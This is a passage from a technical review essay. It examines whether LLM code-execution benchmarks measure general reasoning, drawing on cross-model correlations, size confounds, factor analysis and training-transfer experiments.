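*Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) compares three copies of a single model, Qwen3-8B. Each copy was trained on the same 1,353 school maths questions, but with solutions in a different form: words, Python, or Lean, a language for programs and computer-checked proofs. On 500 new questions, the two copies that wrote programs did better than the one that reasoned in words, and there was no significant difference between Python and Lean. This fits the view that execution matters more than the choice of language. But no copy had to simulate its own program, so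 the comparison can't separate the benefit of writing code from the benefit of running it.

Tong and colleagues found that average scores on these tasks were almost the same in code and in words, which is mildly encouraging for the proxy proposal. If simulating code had been far easier or harder than reasoning in words, code scores would have been a poor guide to scores in words.

### How far the equal averages go

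The scores match partly because every model scored zero in all three conditions on ten of the 40 tasks, which contained 106 problems. Some of these were sorting tasks, which Python can do in one line, so the wording or marking may have been at fault. At the other end, 180 short arithmetic problems made up a sixth of the set but supplied over two-fifths of the correct answers in words. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to performance on the many kinds of problem in between.

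Averaging also hides differences between models, because they partly cancel out. GPT-4o mini did 1.2 points worse with simulated code than with words, while Codestral did 0.8 points better. Both differences are statistically significant by the usual test. In the original, larger run, Codestral scored 19.9% in words and 23.1% with simulated code, so the choice of tasks can also affect the result.

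Tong and colleagues don't report how often words and simulated code solved the same problems, but their significance test makes a rough estimate possible. They used the McNemar test, which ignores every attempt on which the two conditions agree. If words alone succeeded *b* times and simulated code alone succeeded *c* times, then approximately:

```
z = |b − c| / √(b + c)
```

The 0.15-point difference makes |*b* − *c*| about 30, and the reported p-value of 0.39 corresponds to a *z* of about 0.86. Together, these put *b* + *c* at roughly 1,200, so the two conditions disagreed on about 6% of the 20,034 attempts.

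On this estimate, models succeeded both ways on about 14% of attempts and failed both ways on about 80%. Where at least one way worked, both worked roughly 70% of the time. If the successes had been unrelated, both ways would have worked on 3% of attempts. The overlap is far larger than that, which is the kind of evidence the paired experiments lack. But the set mixes short sums with network problems that hardly any model could solve, and this difference in difficulty would produce much overlap by itself. The overlap within each task, for each model, would be more informative.

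A more basic limit is that the model wrote the program itself, whereas a code execution benchmark supplies it. If the program was wrong, the model could simulate it perfectly and still give a wrong answer. The model might also have ignored its program and reasoned directly from the question, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge. The two conditions would then be nearly the same apart from the added code, and equal scores would be unsurprising.

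They also had models translate programs back into ordinary language and added the translation to the original question. If code leaves out something useful, the translation should help less than reasoning that was in words from the start. In the main test the difference wasn't significant. But in a closer look at Claude Haiku 4.5, the translations did help less, so either they or the programs had lost something useful. The model scored 32.7% with the question alone, 55.7% with reasoning originally in words, and between 42.4% and 50.0% with translated code, depending on how many example translations the prompt contained.

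Tong and colleagues also prove, for a simplified mathematical model, that code can't do worse than words. The model divides each piece of reasoning into useful information and irrelevant variation, such as the choice between two phrases with the same meaning. The expected error is then:

```
error = error from using the useful information + vᵀΣv
```

Here *v* is how much the predictor relies on the irrelevant parts, and Σ is how much those parts vary. The proof assumes that code and words contain the same useful information, and that words have all the irrelevant variation of code plus some of their own. The second term can then never be larger for code than for words. The proof is sound, but its conclusion follows almost directly from what it assumes. The wording of a real problem may contain useful hints that a program leaves out, which the paper lists among its limitations.

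The main models in the study were mostly small or old, so two stronger ones were also tested on 350 problems. GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% in words, 41.4% with simulated code and 54.0% with run code, a pattern much like that of the smaller models. It is unclear whether Claude Opus 4.6 did better in words or with simulated code. It scored 52.7% in words and 73.4% with simulated code, but the first figure is based on 330 replies and the second on only 158, apparently because the software couldn't read the others. If every missing reply counts as wrong, the scores become 49.7% in words and 33.1% with simulated code.

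### When code seemed to help

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) were more optimistic about getting models to think in code. In *Chain of Code*, they had a model write a program for each problem, let Python run the lines it could, and had the model simulate the rest, such as a call to a function that decides whether a remark is sarcastic. On 23 difficult tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, this method scored 84%, compared with 72% for step-by-step reasoning in words.

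The gain depended on the interpreter. When text-davinci-003, an older model, had to simulate the whole program itself, it scored 63% if it wrote down the intermediate states and 57% if it didn't, compared with 72% for reasoning in words. The tasks probably contributed to the lower scores, since they included recommending films and other problems that don't fit naturally into a program.

Puerto, Tutek and colleagues (2024), in *Code Prompting Elicits Conditional Reasoning Abilities in Text+Code LLMs*, did find a benefit without running anything. They studied questions about rules and conditions, such as whether someone qualifies for a loan. A model first rewrote the text as code and then answered from the rewritten version. A made-up example might look like this:

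```
# You qualify if you have a job and no unpaid debts.
if has_job and not has_unpaid_debts:
    qualifies = True
```

Three models answered five sets of questions, each written both as code and in words, and scored higher on the code version in 11 of the 15 comparisons. The largest gain was on a set of questions about board games that needed several steps of reasoning, where GPT-3.5 scored 27.8 out of 100 in words and 50.3 in code. On a set about applying written rules, its score fell from 63.0 in words to 55.0 in code.

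Puerto and colleagues think code helped the models keep track of facts. They interrupted GPT-3.5 after each step and asked about the facts it had to remember. Even on problems it went on to solve, it got 39% to 71% of these checks wrong when working from text, but 4% to 15% when working from code. The comparison isn't quite even, because the checks on text asked whether a statement was true, while the checks on code asked for the value of a variable.

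Unlike a normal code execution task, these prompts also kept the original text as comments, like the first line of the example. When Puerto and colleagues removed the comments, GPT-3.5's scores fell by 5 to 17 points, and on one set of board-game questions the drop cancelled the whole gain. Keeping the comments but replacing the code with irrelevant code also lowered the scores, by about 3 to 10 points. The models did best when they had both the problem in words and a program that matched it, whereas a code execution benchmark gives them only the program.

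## Do models that execute code well also reason well on other tests?

Models that execute code well usually reason well on other tests too, but models that do well on one test tend to do well on nearly all of them. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) compared 4,395 models on 19 tasks, from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects, and found an average rank correlation of 0.64 between two tasks. A correlation of about that size between code execution and a reasoning test is therefore typical.

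If scores on two tests correlate across models, a tester can use one to predict the other. Longer items could explain the agreement in the paired experiments, but not here, because every model takes the same two tests. The correlation still doesn't show that models use the same ability for both. Larger models may know more capital cities and also execute code better, without one helping the other. For discriminant validity, code execution scores should therefore correlate more strongly with scores on following a procedure in words than with scores on trivia.

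### Executing programs and writing them

In *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) tested 15 models on their benchmark, REval. REval has four kinds of question about a program: whether a given line runs, what value and type a variable has after that line, which line runs next, and what the program outputs. They averaged each model's four accuracies into a runtime reasoning score.

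They also gave each model a consistency score. A model gets no credit for a correct output if it wrongly predicted whether the line runs, since it shouldn't be able to answer the harder question without the easier one. They then compared both scores with results on HumanEval, a set of 164 problems in which a model writes a Python function from a description:

| Scores | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Runtime reasoning and HumanEval | 0.772 |
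| Consistency and HumanEval | 0.724 |
| Runtime reasoning and consistency | 0.940 |

The two measures of executing code agree more with each other than with writing code, which looks like the right pattern. However, Chen and colleagues calculated both from the same answers, and a model that gets everything right is bound to be consistent. The 0.940 is therefore very weak evidence that two separate tests agree.

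A fairer comparison is between two kinds of question, predicting a program's output and predicting the next line it will run. In the scores that Chen and colleagues list for 15 models, the two correlate at only 0.51, and at 0.14 without GPT-4-Turbo, by far the strongest model. Mistral 7B was third best at predicting the next line and second worst at predicting outputs. The format of the next-line question may partly explain the weak correlation, since seven models scored below 10% on it. Still, when two tests of code execution agree this poorly, it is hard to say which should be used to measure reasoning.

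The correlations with HumanEval are also imprecise. With 15 models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.772 runs from about 0.43 to 0.92. Even this interval is too narrow, because seven of the models were versions of Code Llama or descended from it, so they are not independent. REval takes some of its programs from HumanEval, which could make the two sets of scores agree more closely.

A model can improve at writing code without improving much at executing it. Gu and colleagues found that many models with high HumanEval scores did not show a matching improvement on CRUXEval. Chen and colleagues found the same with two Magicoder models, which were made by training Code Llama further. The extra training made them better at writing programs, but they scored only about 41% on runtime reasoning, compared with 39.4% for the model they started from. A correlation between the two skills in one generation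 of models may therefore weaken in the next if developers train for only one of them.

In *CRUXEVAL-X*, Xu, Cao and colleagues (2024) translated CRUXEval's Python functions into 18 other programming languages and tested 24 models on the same 500 functions in each. They report an average correlation between languages of 0.75 for predicting inputs and 0.79 for predicting outputs. The correlation was highest between JavaScript and TypeScript, which are closely related, at 0.87 for inputs and 0.91 for outputs. Racket, which has a very different syntax, correlated least with the other languages.

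These figures are cosine similarities, which are higher than ordinary correlations would be. If a model gets equally many questions right in two languages, the cosine similarity is the share of its correct answers that are on the same questions. Models got about 42% of the input questions right on average, so the similarity would be at least 0.42 even if success in one language were unrelated to success in another. If Xu and colleagues compared results question by question, as the size of their figures suggests, a similarity of 0.75 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.57, which is rather low for the same functions in a different notation.

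### Simulating a simpler machine

Wu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models*, compared a close relative of code execution with tests of mathematics and science. In their benchmark, TMBench, a model simulates a tag system, a very simple kind of computer that can in principle carry out any computation. It works on a row of symbols. At each step, the model reads the first symbol, adds the symbols that a rule gives for it to the end of the row, and deletes the first two. One of their examples begins like this:

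```
Rules:   A→EDABC   B→D   C→EEEDD   D→BC   E→D

Start    BAEEC
Step 1   EECD      (read B, add D, delete BA)
Step 2   CDD       (read E, add D, delete EE)
Step 3   DEEEDD    (read C, add EEEDD, delete CD)
```

The task needs no arithmetic or knowledge of Python, and it contains no famous algorithm for a model to recognise. Wu and colleagues used 100 of these systems, each running for up to 30 steps, and counted how often a model completed a whole run without a mistake.

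Across 12 models, this pass rate correlated at 0.88 with the average score on AIME 2024 and MATH500 (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The correlation was weakest with MMLU Pro, a broad academic exam that depends more on knowledge, as one would hope for a proxy for reasoning.

With only 12 models, however, the 95% confidence interval around 0.88 runs from about 0.62 to 0.97. The study as a whole covered models with 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters, some with a reasoning mode and some without. A larger size or a reasoning mode could raise a model's scores on both kinds of test.

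*The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) reports a different ordering of correlations for a task in which models write out tree-structured expressions and read them back. Scores on this task correlated strongly with code benchmarks and least with mathematics. For one part of the task, the rank correlation with MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU Pro, was 0.98. Each comparison covered only 7 to 10 models and used scores reported by the models' developers, who don't all test in the same way. With so few models, the order of the correlations could easily change if one or two models changed rank.

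The 0.98 correlation is suspiciously high, because reading back a nested expression has little to do with answering exam questions about law or medicine. A simpler explanation is that some models are better at nearly everything.

### How much of the correlation comes from size?

The most obvious reason for a model to be better at nearly everything is that it is larger. Chen and colleagues tested 13 open models with published sizes, from 2 to 34 billion parameters, and found a correlation of 0.85 between runtime reasoning and the logarithm of size (which counts each doubling as an equal step). If HumanEval scores followed size equally closely, size alone would produce a correlation of about 0.72 (0.85 × 0.85) between the two tests, compared with the 0.77 they found.

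A partial correlation estimates how closely two tests would be related among models of the same size. Suppose a code execution test and a reasoning test correlate at 0.72, and each correlates at 0.80 with size. Then:

```
partial correlation = (r_cr − r_cs × r_rs) / √((1 − r_cs²)(1 − r_rs²))
                    = (0.72 − 0.80 × 0.80) / √(0.36 × 0.36)
                    = 0.08 / 0.36
                    = 0.22
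```

Here *c* is code execution, *r* is reasoning and *s* is size, so *r_cr* is the correlation between the two tests. Size alone would produce a correlation of 0.64, and only the excess over 0.64 is evidence of a direct relationship.

The result depends heavily on how closely the tests follow size. With the correlation between the tests still at 0.72:

| Each test's correlation with size | Correlation expected from size alone | Partial correlation |
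|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 0.85 | 0.72 | about 0 |

The same 0.72 could therefore reflect a fairly strong relationship or none at all, and small samples make it harder to tell which. With 15 models, the 95% confidence interval around a partial correlation of 0.22 runs from about −0.35 to 0.67. A tester would need about 80 models for the interval to exclude zero.

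Holding model size fixed can also remove too much of the correlation. Among children, shoe size correlates with reading ability only because both increase with age, so controlling for age correctly removes the correlation. Vocabulary also increases with age, but knowing more words helps children read, so controlling for age removes part of a real connection. Similarly, if larger models are better at keeping track of changing values, and this helps them with both programs and stories, then controlling for size removes part of what the proxy is supposed to measure.

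The relevant figure depends on the claim. The raw correlation is enough for predicting which models will reason well, but the benchmark should at least predict this better than model size does, since a published size is easier to look up than any benchmark is to run. The raw correlation is not enough to show that both tests measure a particular shared ability, because it could arise solely from larger models being better in general.

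Size is also an incomplete measure of how advanced a model is. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 have the same number of parameters, but R1, which was trained for reasoning, did far better in Gao and colleagues' code execution tests. A study that mixes ordinary and reasoning models would need to account for this training as well as size.

### Separating size from ability

Kearns tried to separate the two with a much larger sample. The data were scores on the 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, taken from a public leaderboard of open models that stopped accepting submissions in March 2025. Kearns fitted a curve for each task showing how scores rise with model size, then compared the differences the curves left unexplained. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size accounted for some, but far from all, of the tendency of models that do well on one task to do well on others.

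Kearns then used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities that could explain why scores on many tests correlate. In the version that ignored model size, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared and was the largest influence on 15 of the 19 tasks. Size explained about 47% of the differences between models on this factor, and Kearns argues that the factor is mostly a stand-in for size and not an ability in its own right.

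Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, builds size into the analysis:

1. Adjust each task's scores for guessing, and stretch the scale near both ends, where scores change slowly with size. On a task with four choices, guessing gets 25%, so a score of 62.5%, halfway between guessing and perfection, becomes 0.
2. Assume that each language model has a few hidden abilities. Kearns used five, a number suggested by a statistical test.
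3. Let each ability depend partly on the logarithm of the model's size and partly on everything else about the model.
4. Treat the score on each task as a weighted sum of the abilities, plus an error specific to that task, such as confusion over its wording.
5. Find the weights that fit all the scores best. They show which tasks depend on which ability.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to two equations:

```
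ability        = w × log(size) + remainder
adjusted score = sum of (weight × ability) + task error
```

Three main factors now replace the large single one, and they account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The 41% factor matters most for tasks such as counting objects and looking things up in a table, and it starts to increase at a smaller model size than the others. The 36% factor matters most for sarcasm, humour and judgements about causes, and moderately for logical deduction.

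The 14% factor is the closest to code execution. It matters most for Tracking shuffled objects, where the model must work out who has what after people swap things several times, and Temporal sequences, where it must work out from an account of someone's day when they could have gone somewhere. The factor appears mostly in the largest models.

If this grouping is right, it partly supports the proponents of code execution tests, because it suggests that keeping track of changes is a separate ability from common sense. But it also counts against using these tests as a proxy for general reasoning, because logical deduction depends more on a different factor. No task in Kearns's analysis involved executing a program, so grouping code execution with object tracking is still a guess.

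The grouping doesn't depend on including size, either. When Kearns left size out but kept the adjusted scores, almost the same three factors appeared. The adjustment in step 1 therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Size still explained between 38% and 55% of the differences between models on each of the three factors.

Kearns also tested how well the abilities predicted scores on a task left out of the analysis. The structured capabilities model beat the main existing method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. Its largest error, about five times the average, was on Temporal sequences, so even with this method, a language model's other scores poorly predicted its score on that task.

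These results are also hard to apply to code execution because the models couldn't write out their steps. The leaderboard simply took the answer letter to which a model assigned the highest probability. Tracking swaps is much harder without writing down each one. The ability that appeared mostly in the largest models may therefore be tracking changes without notes, and a smaller model might do just as well if it could write out its steps.

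### Do people and models find the same programs hard?

Researchers can also look for shared abilities by checking whether people and models make mistakes on the same programs. If they do, they may be struggling with the same thing.

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, reused an experiment in which 50 computer science students predicted the outputs of 20 short Python and JavaScript functions. Each function came in five versions that all did the same thing. Besides the original, there was a version with meaningless names, one with misleading names, one whose steps sat in a confusing tangle of jumps, and one with both meaningless names and the tangle. Le and colleagues gave these to seven small models and compared which items each model and the students found hard:

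| Model | Type | Accuracy across versions | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Mini | Reasoning | 3–6% | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B | Reasoning | 52–64% | 0.37 |
| SmolLM3 3B | Reasoning | 33–45% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Reasoning | 5–6% | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Coding | 9–13% | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 12–23% | 0.08 |
| Code Llama 7B | Coding | 10–13% | 0.02 |

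The students' average accuracy ranged from 31% to 40%. Only the four reasoning models' results had statistically significant correlations with the students' results. Le and colleagues conclude that reasoning models fail for some of the same reasons as people, while the other models fail for different reasons.

The tangled versions require a reader to track which part of the program runs next as well as the values of the variables, which may be one source of difficulty that students and models share. Accuracy fell from 40% on the originals to 34% on the tangled versions for the students, and from 64% to 57% for DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B.

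With misleading names, DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B dropped to 52%, but the most experienced students improved from 40% to 56%. That group was small, so the improvement may be due to chance. If it is real, experienced programmers may stop trusting the names and read the code more carefully, which the models apparently don't do.

The correlations are modest. A rank correlation of 0.37 means that the order of difficulty for people accounts for about 14% of the variation in the order for the model. With so few students, the human order is uncertain, which would lower the correlation even if the model's order matched the true human order exactly.

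The highest correlation is also hard to interpret, because Phi-4 Mini got almost everything wrong. With a plain prompt it solved none of the original functions, but with a worked example and an instruction to go line by line it solved 65% of them. Its average therefore depends more on the prompt than on which programs it can follow. DeepSeek-Coder also went from 0% to 20% with the better prompt, so the correlations for coding models may be near zero partly because some models didn't answer properly, not because they follow code differently.

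Two solvers that use different methods can also find the same items hard simply because those items are longer or more complex. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) reports that newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 mini, were less successful at predicting a program's input when the program was more complex. This held for each of nine measures of complexity, with correlations between −0.15 and −0.67.

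Some of the agreement Le and colleagues found may have equally general causes, since both the students and the best model usually did better on Python than on JavaScript. The agreement would be stronger evidence if people and models still struggled with the same items when all the programs were in one language and equally complex.

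## Does training on code execution improve other kinds of reasoning?

Training a model on code execution often makes it slightly better at other kinds of reasoning, but it usually improves code execution much more. The benefit depends on the model and on the form of the training examples.

Training experiments, unlike correlations across models, can test whether executing a program and solving a story problem use the same skill. If they do, practice at one should help with the other. But the practice could also help for reasons unrelated to execution. A model may learn to write out more steps, to put its answer where the grading software expects it, or to imitate a stronger model that wrote the examples. A good experiment therefore needs a control, a copy of the same model that gets the same amount of training on something else.

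Even if training on code execution improves other kinds of reasoning, that doesn't show that an execution score measures reasoning. Suppose training raises a model's score on programs from 45% to 75%, and its score on questions about stories from 50% to 52%. The two tasks probably share some skill, but anyone who saw only the 30-point rise would badly overestimate how much the model's reasoning had improved.

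### Practice at predicting inputs and outputs

In *CODEI/O*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) made 3.5 million training examples from about 455,000 Python files. Half involve predicting the code's output and half its input, as in CRUXEval. The language model DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote the solutions and explained each one in ordinary language. About half of its first attempts were wrong, but Li and colleagues kept the wrong ones because removing them didn't help.

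They trained four models on these examples, then on 1.18 million general instructions. For comparison, they trained other copies of each model on only the general instructions, or on 3.5 million maths problems or questions from the web and then the general instructions.

On average across 14 tests, the code examples added between 1.4 and 2.4 points to the scores from general instructions alone. They also beat the same number of maths or web examples on all four models. However, three of the 14 tests are themselves code execution tasks, and the average gain on those three was larger, at 3.1 to 5.7 points. Without them, the averages from the published scores are:

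| Model | General instructions only | Maths first | Web questions first | Code execution first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 56.9 | 57.3 | 57.3 | 59.0 |
| DeepSeek Coder v2 Lite | 54.5 | 54.8 | 54.3 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 54.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 62.3 | 63.6 | 63.1 | 63.2 |

All four models still gained from the code examples, but Llama and Gemma gained more from the maths examples. Two of the remaining 11 tests are maths tests, which favours the maths data. Without those two, code and maths helped Llama about equally, and maths still helped Gemma more. Code execution was clearly the best choice only for the two models that already specialised in code.

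The gains on mathematics and logic were mostly small. On GSM8K (school maths) and MATH (competition maths), the four models improved by 0.3 to 3.9 points compared with training on general instructions alone. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, the changes ranged from −0.2 to +1.1 points, and every model still scored below 15%. Qwen improved by 5.6 points on KorBench, which tests reasoning with unfamiliar rules, but the other three models improved by only 1.1 to 1.3 points.

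Imitating DeepSeek-V2.5 doesn't seem to explain the whole benefit. Li and colleagues had the same model rewrite the answers to the web questions. Training on the new answers worked better than training on the old ones, but not as well as training on code execution. But they compared averages over all 14 tests, including three execution tasks, which may account for some of the difference.

They also trained Qwen without the programs in the prompts. It saw only a description of each problem and an input or output, and learned to produce the same working as before. Its average over all 14 tests was 56.8, compared with 57.2 with the programs and 54.8 without any of this training. Most of the benefit therefore came from worked solutions to many different problems and didn't depend on reading code.

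Training Qwen on problems described in words, without the programs, also raised its score for predicting outputs on CRUXEval from 60.0% to 65.3%. This is some of the best evidence for a shared skill, although DeepSeek had seen the programs when it wrote the training solutions, so some of the working may still have followed the code closely.

In another variant, Li and colleagues replaced DeepSeek's wrong solutions with the correct answers, without any working. Qwen's CRUXEval output score rose from 64.9% to 67.6%, but its average over all the tests fell from 57.2 to 56.6, so a developer who looked only at CRUXEval would have chosen the worse training data.

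### The same traces in code and in words

Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, wanted training examples without the mistakes that language models make when they write out their reasoning. They ran Python programs with a debugging tool that recorded each line as it ran and each change to a variable. Qwen3-32B then rewrote each trace as an explanation in ordinary language. They trained two smaller models on the resulting set of about 15,000 examples.

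They also trained copies on other material from the same source: the raw traces, the programs alone, and solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote without seeing a trace, as in CodeI/O. The average scores across seven measures of coding, maths, science and other reasoning were:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 58.2 |
| Writing the program | 47.2 | 45.7 |
| Raw traces | 36.4 | 41.7 |
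| Solutions written without traces | 56.9 | 57.8 |
| Traces retold in words | 58.5 | 61.5 |

Training on raw traces, the most direct practice at executing code, reduced performance the most. The smaller model's score on the maths questions in LiveBench, a broad set of reasoning tests, fell from 59.5% to 3.1%. Jung and colleagues attribute the losses to the difference between the format of a trace and ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The model may have kept much of its mathematical ability but stopped working through problems in words.

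Retelling the traces turned the loss into a gain, but over half of the larger model's improvement came from coding. Its coding score rose from 45.8% to 58.2%, while its maths scores barely changed, falling by 1.3 points on LiveBench and rising by 0.8 on MATH500. It improved by 4.2 points on BIG-Bench Hard and 4.5 on graduate-level science.

The smaller model's largest gain was also on BIG-Bench Hard, from 75.5% to 81.4%. But the copy trained on solutions written without traces reached 81.3%, so this gain didn't depend on accurate traces.

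Some of the improvement may have come from repeating less and finishing more answers, rather than from reasoning better. After training on the retold traces, the larger model wrote about 30% less on LiveBench, and the number of answers that hit the length limit fell from 116 to 54.

Training on code may also help for reasons that have little to do with execution. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* reports 3,331 experiments that trained models on code after disrupting either its structure or its meaning. Disrupting the structure hurt performance more, particularly on maths and code tasks. If code helps mainly because it is structured, better reasoning after training is weak evidence that models reason by executing procedures.

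### Rewarding correct answers

The largest gains in mathematics come from *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and training makes the behaviour that earns rewards more likely. The model writes its own problems, and a Python interpreter checks the answers. It practises predicting a program's outputs, predicting its inputs, and writing a program from a description and example inputs and outputs.

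The model earns a reward for each correct answer and for writing problems of a useful difficulty. The reward for writing a problem is 1 minus the model's success rate on it, except that it is zero if the model always or never solves the problem. For example, the model earns 0.75 for writing a problem that it solves one time in four.

The average scores before and after training were:

| Model | Writing code | Mathematics |
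|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

Zhao and colleagues compare these results with six models that other researchers had trained to write code by reinforcement learning. Those models improved in maths by only 0.65 points on average, but four of them started from an instruction-trained version of Qwen that already scored 37.0, so they had less room for easy gains. The other two make a fairer comparison. They started from the 7B Coder model and improved by 3.6 and 4.6 points, while Absolute Zero improved by 15.2.

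The instruction-trained Qwen scored 37.0 without training on code execution, close to the 38.4 and 39.1 that the two 7B models scored with it. Much of their improvement may therefore be ability that ordinary instruction training would also have brought out.

Training Qwen2.5-7B on output prediction alone raised its maths average from 27.5 to 32.0. Adding input prediction raised it to 33.3, and adding program writing raised it to 38.4. Output prediction, the one task that output-only benchmarks test, therefore accounted for 4.5 of the 10.9 points. The largest gain, 5.1 points, came from adding program writing, which a code execution benchmark doesn't test.

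Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, reward intermediate states as well as final answers. Their model divides a program into blocks and writes down the variables after each one. More complicated blocks count for more:

```
process reward = 2 × (weight of blocks before the first mistake) / (weight of all blocks)
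answer reward  = 2 if every block and the final answer are correct, otherwise 0
```

Suppose a program has four blocks of equal weight and the model makes its first mistake in the third. It gets a process reward of 1 and no answer reward, even if its final answer is right. A perfect trace with the right answer earns 4 in total, so the model can't earn the full reward by guessing the answer.

With this method, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 82.6% on three tests of output prediction, up from 70.4% with the best prompt before training. Qin and colleagues also report an average gain of 5.33 points in mathematics without maths training. That gain is substantial, but some of it may come from the warm-up stage, in which the model learned from solutions by the much larger Qwen3-32B.

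### When only the execution score rises

Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on execution traces from about 300,000 Python functions. The model's CRUXEval output score rose from 37.8% to 79.7% with the trace format that worked best on that test. Training on outputs alone raised it to only 49.3%.

Mixing execution traces into ordinary training on code, as 5% or 10% of the data, raised GSM8K scores from 66.3% to 67.5% at best. That gain is about 16 of the benchmark's 1,319 questions and could easily be chance. Scores for writing code rose by less than two points. With other trace formats, GSM8K scores were slightly lower than with no traces.

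This is a fairly weak test of transfer, because even the best mix raised CRUXEval output prediction by only 2.4 points. A model that has hardly improved at execution has little improvement to transfer to other tasks.

Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025), in *CWM*, reports an experiment in which execution improved much more. The team trained several models with 8 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens, then gave each a different mixture for another trillion. Adding Python traces to a mixture that already contained proposed code changes from GitHub had these effects:

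| Test | Without traces | With traces |
|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval, predicting outputs | 44.6% | 73.9% |
| CRUXEval, predicting inputs | 45.8% | 51.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 18.6% | 18.4% |

In a comparison of two models, a gain of 29 points in output prediction brought no visible gain on SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real software problems for a model to fix as an agent. The comparison is well controlled, since both models got the same total amount of training. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* cites this result as a reason to measure execution separately from agents' performance.

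The experiment could have missed an effect of traces on reasoning. With 500 problems, chance could hide a gain of up to about five points. An agent can also run the code instead of simulating it, and fixing software requires finding the right files and changing them correctly. The comparison includes no maths or logic tests, where a benefit might have been easier to see.

The result for predicting inputs may therefore matter more. Both CRUXEval tasks use the same functions, yet the gain on input prediction was only about a fifth of the gain on output prediction. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues found that adding examples of output prediction to their ordinary code training raised output scores by 5.4 points but lowered input scores by 1.8. If training on output prediction helps so little with input prediction, it seems unlikely to help much with planning or theory of mind.

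### Why new items may not be enough

These experiments also create a measurement problem. New items prevent models from memorising the answers, but a developer can produce training data with the same generator or a similar one.

A model could train on a million ten-instruction programs from the simple generator described earlier and almost certainly never see one from the test. It would still see each of the 75 possible instructions more than 100,000 times, along with the test's layout, question style and range of numbers. A high score on new programs would show that it could execute them, but would be weaker evidence of its other reasoning abilities than the same score from a model that hadn't trained on such programs.

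Leaked test items are a different problem. If a model has seen the questions and answers, its score may be false even as a measure of executing those programs, and replacing the items fixes this. If it has practised on the same kind of program, replacing the items changes nothing. (A model may also have memorised a particular famous algorithm, which is a separate problem again.)

Li and colleagues checked for leaks by searching for runs of 13 words that appeared in both their training data and the tests. They flagged 21.5% of the questions in their own LeetCode output test, mostly because related problems shared a description. Removing these questions left the gains almost unchanged. Qwen improved by 3.8 points with the flagged questions and 3.9 without them, which is good evidence that leaked questions didn't cause the gain. But the gain could still come from practice on similar programs,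 and Li and colleagues say some overlap in patterns is unavoidable.

Zhao and colleagues used no outside problems for training, but they class CRUXEval as "in-distribution" because it tests the kind of task the model practised. They emphasise their results in maths and in writing code more. Anyone using code execution as a proxy for reasoning should at least separate results on practised tasks from results on other tasks.

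Qin and colleagues trained on programs from LeetCode, a programming competition website, after removing those that were nearly identical to test programs. Their largest gain, 18.4 points, was on LiveCodeBench, which takes some of its programs from the same site. The gain on CRUXEval was 8.2 points. Familiarity with LeetCode's style of program probably helped on LiveCodeBench, though that benchmark may also have been easier to improve on for other reasons.

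Comparisons between models become unreliable when only some have been trained on code execution. *CodeReasoner* (2025) reports that a specially trained model with 7 billion parameters beat GPT-4o by 3.5% on average at predicting inputs and outputs. That isn't enough to conclude that the smaller model was better at reasoning in general. Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model scored 83.4% on CRUXEval outputs without a reasoning mode, compared with 72.5% for Qwen3-32B. But on graduate-level science questions, Meta's model scored 40.6% and Qwen scored 49.5%.

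### Withholding whole families of programs

Withholding whole families of programs is a better defence than using new items. A tester might publish straight-line programs and loops but keep recursive functions and text-rewriting rules private. Suppose a new model scores 40 points higher than its predecessor on the published families and 5 points higher on the private ones. The 5-point gain is a better guide to how much its general ability to execute programs has improved. An average over all four families would hide this difference, so the tester should report the published and private scores separately.

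The private families have to require different operations from the published ones. If they only renamed variables or used larger numbers, most of the practice on the published families would still help. The private families should also be about as hard as the published ones, because a model can't show much improvement on programs that are already very easy for it or that remain far too hard.

Some existing results roughly approximate this test. After Qin and colleagues trained their model on Python, its average score rose by 12.2 points on three sets of Python programs but by only 3.11 points across 17 other programming languages. The tests may differ in difficulty, but the gap suggests that much of what the model learned was specific to Python or to the kinds of programs it was trained on.

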